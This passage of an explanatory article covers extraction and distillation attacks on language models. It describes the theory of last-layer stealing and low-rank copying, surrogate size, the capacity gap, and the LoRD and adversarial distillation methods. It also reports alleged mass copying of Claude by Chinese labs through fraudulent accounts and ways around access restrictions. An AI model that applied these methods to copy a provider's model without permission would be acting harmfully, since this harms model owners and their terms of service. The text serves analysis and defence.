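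The attack doesn't recover anything below the last layer, so the copier can't run the model. The missing layers, which turn a prompt into a hidden state, hold most of what makes the model useful. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) tries to look one layer deeper by measuring how many numbers are needed to specify a hidden state. This can be smaller than the rank, just as points on a circle span a two-dimensional plane but can each be located with one number. If a narrow nonlinear layer feeds the last one, the gap between the rank and this smaller number reveals it.

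TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*, an interview with the first author, covers remedies that OpenAI and Google put in place. In principle, a provider can return fewer scores or make them less precise, which makes each logit harder to obtain.

### Logit rank as a measure of capacity

The rank of the last layer concerns only the next token. Theorists have asked whether a similar rank for whole continuations determines how hard a language model is to copy. If so, the number of queries needed might depend on that rank instead of the parameter count.

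*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) represents a language model as a table with a row for every possible opening of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that opening. If the table has rank S, S numbers are enough to summarise any opening. One such model is the hidden Markov model, an early kind of language model that moves at random between S hidden states and emits a token from each. The copier can supply any opening and receives a continuation sampled from the model.

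Liu and Moitra proved that a copier can then learn the model with a query count and running time polynomial in S, 1/η, the text length T and the vocabulary size. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy is within η of the victim in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any event. They suggest rank as a proxy for how hard a model is to steal.

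Modern language models don't have low rank in this sense. Two different openings usually lead to almost entirely different continuations, so the rows of the table barely overlap and none is a combination of the others. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) therefore uses logits instead of probabilities. In its table, a row might be the opening "The cat sat on the", and a column might be the continuation "mat and" with the next token "purred". The entry is the log-probability of "purred" after "The cat sat on the mat and", minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. The rank of this table is the model's logit rank.

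They built such tables, with up to 10,000 openings and continuations, for five open models from the OLMo, Llama, Mamba and Gemma families. Tables of fairly low rank approximated them well. The i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most tables. When α is above 1/2, some fixed rank achieves a given relative error however large the table grows, while below 1/2 the necessary rank grows with the table. OLMo-7b had an α of about 0.54, and an untrained version of OLMo-1b had 0.37, so the structure comes from training and not just from the architecture.

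Golowich and colleagues also proved that a model has exact logit rank d or lower if and only if a simple recurrent model with a state of d numbers can reproduce it. The recurrent model multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the latest token, then computes the next logits from the state. A copier who can request the logits after any text can learn such a model in polynomial time. But a low rank doesn't make a model easy to copy for someone who sees only its ordinary output, because even a model of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity, a problem that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can solve from random samples.

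Real models are only approximately low-rank, and Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, extend the result to them. They assume that the copier gets the exact logits for every token after any text, and that tables of rank d, built from vectors of bounded length, match the victim's logits to within a small average error ε. Their algorithm then produces a copy within distance ε* of the victim, using a number of queries of order

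T¹³ · d⁴ · V⁴ / ε*⁴

where V is the vocabulary size and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The victim's parameter count doesn't appear in it. If a service returns only sampled tokens, the copier can estimate the logits by repeating each query many times, and the theorem still holds at a higher cost.

The formula is useless as a practical estimate. For texts of ten tokens, a vocabulary of 1,000, rank 100 and ε* = 0.1, it gives 10³⁷ queries. Like the bounds from the VC dimension, it describes the worst case.

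The assumption about the error ε leaves a bigger gap. The theorem requires ε to shrink at least as fast as d^(−9.5) as the rank d increases, and to be smaller still for long texts and large vocabularies. Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo2-1b at ranks from 5 to 500, and it shrank only as about d^(−0.1). At that rate, the rank must increase about 1,000-fold to halve the error. Choosing a higher rank doesn't help, because the permitted error falls much faster than the actual one. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in the exponent but still regard the result as the first guarantee of its kind for a plausible model of modern language models.

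They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000 and produced roughly readable text, including the sentence "One day was a little girl". The approach can therefore capture some real language, but training a surrogate would currently give a copier a much more useful model.

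## Copying large language models into smaller ones

Copiers of language models usually work from text alone. They take a model that someone else has already pretrained, often one with openly published weights, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Here the examples are prompts paired with the victim's answers. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

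L = −Σ log q(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the surrogate gives to the victim's next token. This is the hard-label cross-entropy from the image attacks, added up over every token of the answer. If the victim wrote "Paris is the capital of France", training makes the surrogate more likely to continue "Paris is the" with "capital".

In sequence-level distillation, the copier trains the surrogate on text generated by the victim. Methods that compare the models' probabilities directly require both models to divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies often don't. Training on plain text avoids this problem because the copier can divide the victim's answers into the surrogate's own tokens.

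The surrogate is usually much smaller than the victim, mainly because of cost. A larger model costs more to run for every answer. The copier also has to choose from the pretrained models available, since pretraining a new one would cost far more than fine-tuning. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Training the largest took about 30 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

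Large surrogates still did better in early work on language models. BERT came in two sizes, with 12 layers (about 110 million parameters) and 24 layers (about 340 million), and Krishna and colleagues tried mismatched pairs in their attack on BERT-based services. The surrogate was more accurate when it started from the larger BERT, even if the victim was built on the smaller one. A given surrogate, though, was more accurate when the victim was the same size. The two BERT models differ only threefold in size, and the difference is probably much larger for anyone copying today's commercial models.

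### When a better teacher makes a worse student

The strongest victim may not produce the best copy when the surrogate is small. Research on distillation has repeatedly found cases where, beyond some point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which is known as the capacity gap. Cho and Hariharan reported this for image classifiers in 2019 and found that stopping the teacher's training early helped. In 2020, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a "teacher assistant", a medium-sized network that learns from the large teacher and then teaches the small student.

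*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2025) reports that, in experiments with language models below 3 billion parameters, the best teacher's size grew in proportion to the student's.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) give a more general account in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, and fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. The formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. This loss is the student's average cross-entropy on the next token of ordinary text, and lower is better.

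| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L_S | The student's loss after distillation |
| L_T | The teacher's loss |
| N_S | The student's parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary |
| D_S | The number of tokens the student trains on |
| L̃_S | The loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D_S tokens |

The formula is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁·f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

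The remaining letters are constants from the fit: c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315, f₁ = 0.090, A = 2,243, B = 24,181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637 and γ = 0.764.

The first term is the teacher's own loss, which a student with unlimited parameters and data would match. Everything after the plus sign is the student's shortfall in imitating the teacher. The last factor shrinks as the student gets more parameters or tokens. The factor L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, so better teachers are harder to imitate. The square bracket matters most for weak teachers, and it keeps the shortfall small when the student could have done about as well on its own.

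A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. It stops helping once the second rises faster than the first falls.

With ordinary training on 10.9 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, a student with 546 million parameters would have a loss of about 2.52. The table applies the formula to this student with four different teachers. The second column shows how large each teacher would be, by the paper's formula for ordinary training, if its developer had also trained it on 20 tokens per parameter.

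| Teacher's loss | Approximate teacher size | Shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6 billion | 0.03 | 2.53 |
| 2.2 | 2.4 billion | 0.21 | 2.41 |
| 1.8 | 38 billion | 0.55 | 2.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 trillion | 0.93 | 2.43 |

Lowering the teacher's loss from 2.2 to 1.8 reduces the first term by 0.40 and raises the shortfall by 0.34, so the student's loss falls by 0.06. Lowering it further to 1.5 reduces the first term by 0.30 but raises the shortfall by 0.37, so the student gets worse. The best teacher for this student has a loss of about 1.78. That figure is an extrapolation, because the largest teacher that Busbridge and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter had 7.75 billion parameters, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.0. However, stronger teachers did produce worse students in some of their runs.

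If the formula holds for very large teachers, a copier loses little by choosing a victim model that is too strong. Even with the 1.8-trillion-parameter teacher, the student's predicted loss is lower than the 2.52 it would reach by ordinary training.

The teacher's parameter count doesn't appear in the formula. Busbridge and colleagues found that a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produced equally good students if the two teachers had the same loss. The rule that teacher and student should grow in proportion is a special case that holds when developers balance the teachers' size and training data for the computing budget. The victim's size matters to the copier only as far as it makes the victim a better model.

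The student's probabilities also diverged more from the teacher's as the teacher's ability rose. This happened in every case, even when the student's own loss was still improving. A stronger victim may therefore help a copier who wants an accurate model but hinder one who wants a faithful copy.

### What the formula leaves out for a copier

In these experiments, the student received the teacher's probabilities for all 32,168 entries in the vocabulary at every token, whereas a copier usually gets only the token that the victim chose. Keeping only the 128 largest probabilities raised the student's loss by 0.11, almost twice the improvement that the student in the table got from moving to the 38-billion-parameter teacher. Training on the true next token as well removed nearly all of that increase, but the student still had 128 probabilities per token to learn from.

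The students also started from random weights, whereas a copier's surrogate has already learned a great deal. The amounts of training text differ greatly too. GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged about 330 tokens on Chi and colleagues' test prompts, so their 200,000 training answers probably came to about 66 million tokens. The student in the table trained on about 165 times as many. The formula gives a reason why a capacity gap can occur, but a copier can't use its numbers to choose a victim.

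Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. If a developer had to train a teacher for a single distillation, spending the whole budget on ordinary training gave a better student. A copier always has a teacher that someone else has trained, so this advantage applies to copying. Even with an existing teacher, though, ordinary training caught up when given enough text and computing power, which suggests that copying saves effort more than it raises the limit on what a small model can do.

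### Learning from long chains of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. If a service shows the trace, the copier can train on it as well as on the answer. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), training small models on the long traces of strong reasoning models has become the main way to distil reasoning into them.

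Small models may learn badly from such traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. One comparison was between long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. Another was between solutions from ordinary teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The figures below are average scores on five mathematics tests for the six Qwen2.5 students.

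| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long traces. Four Llama students, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. The teacher's size had a weaker effect. Only students below 3 billion parameters did better with the small teacher, and some of the margins are too small to mean much. One of the five tests has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

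Li and colleagues attribute the small students' difficulty to their limited capacity, but their own results show that size isn't the whole explanation. Long traces disadvantaged a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 40.3 when trained on long traces alone and 45.9 when trained on one part long traces to four parts short solutions, which was also better than short solutions alone. The student evidently had enough parameters to score 45.9, so something about training on long traces alone must have lowered its score.

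Part of the problem may be that the students don't stop when they should. Students trained on long traces wrote answers averaging 3,385 tokens, compared with 576 for those trained on short solutions, and in one example the student kept repeating itself without finishing. Li and colleagues also found that the words whose probabilities shifted most were markers of style such as "wait" and "but". A small model can evidently copy the style of careful reasoning without reasoning any better.

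### Does the gap matter in practice?

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeats the experiment with the six Qwen students, using the published code and data, and adds each student's score before distillation. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the original comparison largely showed which teacher did less harm. The students had already been trained extensively to follow instructions and solve problems, and fine-tuning on the teachers' solutions seems to have damaged those skills.

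They also objected that Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved. This isolates the quality of the explanations, but it removes a strong teacher's main advantage, its correct answers to problems that the weaker one can't solve. Their other objection was that some of the students were larger than their teachers, which defeats the usual purpose of distillation.

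The results for the largest students also call for caution, because those above 14 billion parameters were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and with ten times the learning rate. These differences may partly explain the 13.7-point advantage of long traces for the 32-billion-parameter student. Kajitsuka and colleagues found tentative signs that students are harmed less when training updates their weights fewer times, so how a student is trained can matter as well as its size.

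Their own test used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks. They kept the 15 on which the teachers' average score was more than 30 percentage points above the students', so that the students had something to learn. Each student was smaller than its teachers and learned from every correct answer a teacher gave. The large teacher now had 72 billion parameters and the small one 14 billion, while the long and short solutions came from the same two models as before.

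Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks where the weaker teacher produces better students at the smallest sizes, but its advantage shrinks or reverses as the students grow. When the teachers differed in size, this pattern appeared on eight of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped, but when they differed in the length of their solutions, it appeared on only two of ten such tasks.

They conclude that the capacity gap does not consistently dominate, and that a copier should prefer the stronger teacher when the two differ a lot in performance. The results on length support this well. The results on size support it less well, since eight of 11 is a clear majority. However, these results came from single runs on small test sets. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with three random starts each, they found no gap pattern that held across the starts.

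They also found that stronger teachers helped mainly by supplying more correct answers, not better explanations. A copier who can check the answers, as in mathematics or programming, can get the same advantage. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* still lists the poor results of small students with long traces among the established findings, so the dispute isn't entirely over. But the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Very small students often learn poorly from long traces, and a copier can work around this by mixing in short solutions, using a somewhat larger surrogate, or checking whether the copying has helped.

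### Is 2.7 billion parameters enough?

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, tested surrogate size in an attack designed for language models. Their method, LoRD, has the surrogate write two answers of its own to each prompt. As training moves the surrogate towards the victim's answer, the program checks which of the two has become more probable. It treats that one as the better answer, y⁺, and the other as the worse one, y⁻. Leaving out a normalising step, the loss for each prompt is

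L = −log[q(y⁺)/q(y⁻)] − clip(log[q(y_vic)/q(y⁻)])

where y_vic is the victim's answer and "clip" limits how large the second part can get. The surrogate thus learns partly from its own writing, with the victim's answer as a guide, and the copier needs only one query per prompt.

The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo as the victim and Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the surrogate. With only 16 German sentences as queries, the surrogate's BLEU score for translation into English rose from 0.130 to 0.308, compared with 0.377 for the victim. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers reached 0.302. Sixteen sentences are too few to learn German from, so the surrogate must have learned most of it beforehand. Training on the answers probably taught it what kind of output to produce, and 16 human translations might have had the same effect.

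Liang and colleagues say that the surrogate had about 4.5% as many parameters as the victim, GPT-3.5-turbo. This figure assumes that GPT-3.5-turbo has 175 billion parameters, the published size of the older GPT-3, but OpenAI never disclosed the size of GPT-3.5-turbo. If it had 20 billion, the surrogate would have had 40% as many, so the ratio isn't evidence of how far a copier can shrink a model.

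To test the effect of size directly, they used seven surrogates from the OPT family, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on two translation tasks. For German to English, the score rose steadily with the surrogate's size. For Russian to English, it showed no evident improvement below 30 billion parameters, and even the 30-billion-parameter surrogate scored lower than the 1.3-billion-parameter one did on German. They argue that a surrogate needs some grounding in the task, such as Russian text in its pretraining, before it can learn from the victim.

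From these curves, Liang and colleagues conclude that about 2.7 billion parameters appear sufficient to copy a commercial model's skills in a narrow domain. Their results hardly support a general threshold. A model ten times that size was not enough for Russian. Performance on German rose steadily with size, which gives no obvious reason to stop at 2.7 billion, although the later gains may be too small to matter to some copiers.

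A second experiment compared surrogates from different families. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, came close to Llama3-8B, which Liang and colleagues take as confirmation that size stops mattering after 2.7 billion. But OPT, which is also above that threshold at 6.7 billion parameters, did noticeably worse than Phi-3 and the other newer models in the comparison. Phi-3 presumably did better than the larger OPT because it had better pretraining.

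With surrogates below 1 billion parameters, LoRD sometimes did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on one of the translation scores. Liang and colleagues suggest that such a small model has trouble getting started because the method depends on the surrogate's own attempts.

### A 14-billion-parameter student of GPT-5-Chat

Chi and colleagues used a different method, generative adversarial distillation, to get more out of the victim's text. It sets the surrogate against a second model, the discriminator, which gives each answer a score. The discriminator learns to score the victim's answers above the surrogate's by minimising

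L = −log σ(D(y_vic) − D(y_sur))

where D is the score, y_vic and y_sur are the two models' answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function. The surrogate then writes new answers and uses their scores as rewards, so it learns to write answers that the discriminator finds harder to tell from the victim's. Both models keep training as the contest goes on. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator instead, the surrogate soon learned to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

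They use a toy example to illustrate why adversarial training might suit small surrogates. The teacher's distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 has several peaks, but the student can represent only one. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads the student's probability over all the numbers, including some that the teacher rarely produces, whereas adversarial training concentrates it on a peak that the student can reach. A surrogate too small to imitate everything the victim does may similarly do better by imitating part of it well.

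In the main test, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, answered each of 500 chat prompts and then graded the surrogate's answers against its own. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

| Surrogate's parameters | Before copying | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter surrogate trained with adversarial distillation matched the 14-billion-parameter one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, so the better method helped about as much as doubling the surrogate's size. The largest surrogate scored slightly above GPT-5-Chat, a result Chi and colleagues describe as comparable performance.

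This result is much less impressive given the "before copying" column, which shows that the 14-billion-parameter model was already within 1.7 points of GPT-5-Chat before seeing any of GPT-5-Chat's answers. The test therefore barely separates the two models. A good small model can answer everyday chat prompts pleasantly enough that a grader sees little difference, even if the larger model knows far more.

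Longer answers may also have raised the surrogate's score. Its answers averaged 439 tokens after adversarial distillation, compared with 322 before and 329 for GPT-5-Chat, and GPT-4o graded the answers under instructions to reward detail. Chi and colleagues also used the GPT-4o score to choose which saved version of each surrogate to report, which could inflate the result slightly.

Human judges supported the claim that the method improves on ordinary fine-tuning. They preferred its answers more than half the time in almost every comparison, and rejected them less than 30% of the time. But they compared surrogates only with each other, not with GPT-5-Chat, so only GPT-4o's judgments support the claim that the surrogate nearly equals GPT-5-Chat. The study did not test mathematics, programming or factual knowledge, where a weaker model's mistakes would be easier to catch.

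### Narrow skills, style and broad capability

How small a copy can be depends on what the copier wants it to do. Narrow skills are the easiest to copy when the surrogate already has the underlying knowledge. With 64 queries to GPT-3.5-turbo, the Llama3-8B surrogate of Liang and colleagues learned to turn structured data into sentences about as well as the victim. Its BLEU score rose from 8.9 to 20.2, compared with the victim's 19.1. On one test of translating questions into database queries, its score rose from 8.1 to 20.4, though the victim scored 24.4. On summarising, the surrogate was often close to the victim from the start and had little to gain. A few dozen answers won't give a surrogate the knowledge it lacks for a task, as when OPT has to translate from Russian.

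Style also transfers easily, because almost every answer contains examples of it. This includes manners that owners work hard to train, such as staying polite when a user is not. Training the Llama3-8B surrogate on answers to one set of safety prompts lowered the average toxicity of its replies, as scored by an automatic tool, from 7.92 to 4.87 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 3.55 with LoRD. Profanity fell only with ordinary fine-tuning.

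A surrogate can imitate its victim's wording without matching its skill. The 14-billion-parameter surrogate of Chi and colleagues shared fewer word sequences with GPT-5-Chat after adversarial distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning, yet GPT-4o rated the adversarially distilled version higher. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the surrogate's phrasing closer to GPT-5-Chat's but lowered its score from 49.1 to 48.2 on a set of instructions from another source.

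None of these experiments shows that a small surrogate can acquire a large model's knowledge and problem-solving ability across many subjects. A surrogate can learn a new fact from the victim only if some answer contains it, and a new method only if the answers show it often enough for the surrogate to generalise, so answers about translation won't teach it chemistry. The surrogate's size may also limit how much it can retain, but the copier will probably run short of varied answers first. Copying most of what a leading model can do therefore requires far more queries than the few dozen that were enough for a narrow task, and those queries must cover far more subjects.

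## Alleged mass copying of commercial language models

In 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude on a scale far beyond any of these experiments. The laboratories develop large models of their own, so they would not have been limited to small surrogates. There is much better public evidence of how many questions someone asked Claude than of what the laboratories did with the answers.

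### What Anthropic alleged

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. The requests concentrated on coding, the use of software tools, and agentic reasoning, in which a model works through a task in many steps.

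In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused the technology company Alibaba of what it called the largest known attack of this kind on Claude. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes the letter. In September, a third disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven laboratories. The table combines the February and September counts with the June counts from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. All the counts are minimum figures.

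| Laboratory | February | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | no count |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | | | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
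| SenseTime | | | no count |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June count averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, the daily average after 5 June must have been at least 2.2 million. Either the traffic more than tripled or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

Many of the alleged uses of Claude could help a developer but are not distillation in the sense of training on the victim's answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its traffic during one ten-day period to have Claude clean up material that Zhipu had already collected. Some laboratories also used Claude to grade other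 models' answers or to write code for their research.

### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by matching network addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure the accounts shared. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services. Anthropic says the metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

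Several independent clues pointing to one company are stronger evidence than a network address alone, but Anthropic hasn't published the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Resellers make attribution harder because their accounts can carry requests from many customers. Anthropic found traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it had linked to Alibaba. An error in dividing up such traffic could greatly change one laboratory's total without changing the combined total.

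Account records identify who queried a model, but they usually can't show whether the answers were used to train another. SenseTime may be an exception. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which would have left evidence of training in the conversations. For the other laboratories, linking the answers to a finished model requires other evidence, such as tests on that model.

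### What other companies and the US government reported

OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google published a report on hostile distillation early in the year.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt, first seen in early July, to obtain reasoning traces that the company hides from users. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for that link.

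The US government made the broadest accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

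Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period and more than six months after R1's release. DeepSeek later released updated versions of its models, and the agencies may have confused these with the originals. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's claims on particular models.

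The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which states that the amount covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. People who quoted it as the full cost of developing the model were wrong, whether or not any distillation took place.

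It is also somewhat unclear which Claude model Moonshot copied. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The advisory repeats the claim. But Anthropic says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different class of Claude model. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes in any detail was by Zhipu, which eventually gave up.

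### Replies and criticism

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day, saying the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and calling distillation a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). China has also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

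None of the three laboratories that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published its account, and in June Alibaba had not yet answered questions from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1. It said that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-generated text.

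*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a *Global Times* article, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leading American companies. Anthropic also named SenseTime three months later.

The ministry's point about the technique and Tian's point about motives do not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate method, but they object to companies using false identities to do it without permission.

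Criticism of Anthropic's motives is still fair. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and in its February post it uses the campaigns to argue for tighter control of chip exports to China. Critics quoted in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also find it hypocritical for an AI company to object to others training on its outputs when AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work. Fortune (2026) reported the February accusations alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These criticisms concern who is entitled to complain and have no bearing on whether the 16 million exchanges took place.

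### Sixteen million exchanges in tokens

The number of exchanges sounds enormous, but it is small compared with the text used to pretrain a large model. DeepSeek reports that it pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. To compare the two, assume that the copiers kept every exchange and that all of them went into a single model. Only Claude's answers count, since the prompts came from the copiers or their customers. The total is then

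tokens = number of exchanges × average tokens per answer

Anthropic doesn't give the average length, so the table uses three values. The shortest is roughly the length of the GPT-5-Chat answers described earlier, and the longest would suit detailed reasoning or large pieces of code.

| Tokens per answer | Tokens in 16 million answers | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 5.3 billion | 0.04% |
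| 2,000 | 32 billion | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 1.1% |

To match V3's pretraining, each answer would have to contain 925,000 tokens, more than a long novel. The estimate is also generous, because three companies shared the exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each, come to 0.002% of the text it used to pretrain V3.

Alibaba's total is larger, but 151 million answers from Claude still can't have replaced pretraining, in which a model picks up most of its language and general knowledge. At 2,000 tokens each, the answers would contain about 300 billion tokens. That is 0.8% of the roughly 36 trillion Alibaba reported using to pretrain Qwen3, its 2025 model family.

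However, they could have supplied most of the examples a developer needs for fine-tuning. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, less than a tenth of the number of exchanges Anthropic counted in February. Anthropic says that Alibaba turned Claude's written reasoning into fine-tuning data and that Xiaomi prepared data for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its better attempts.

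Token counts can also understate the victim model's contribution. In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, with the grades serving as rewards for reinforcement learning. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but it can influence how a model learns from an answer of several thousand tokens.

### How much of the ability came from Claude

DeepSeek's own research shows that a model can learn a lot from a modest number of another model's answers. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had produced. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, without R1's answers. This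 copying was legitimate because DeepSeek owned R1. The experiment makes it plausible that millions of Claude's answers would help, although a larger model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning has less to gain.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, but it gives no figures. In February it had claimed that the laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, a weaker description than the US agencies' "critical core".

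Outside analysts are more cautious about the size of the effect. Just Security concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, which leaves open how much engineering contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. SCSP, which wants stronger protection for American models, still credits Chinese companies with real engineering progress and says that benchmark scores can't separate that progress from the effects of copying.

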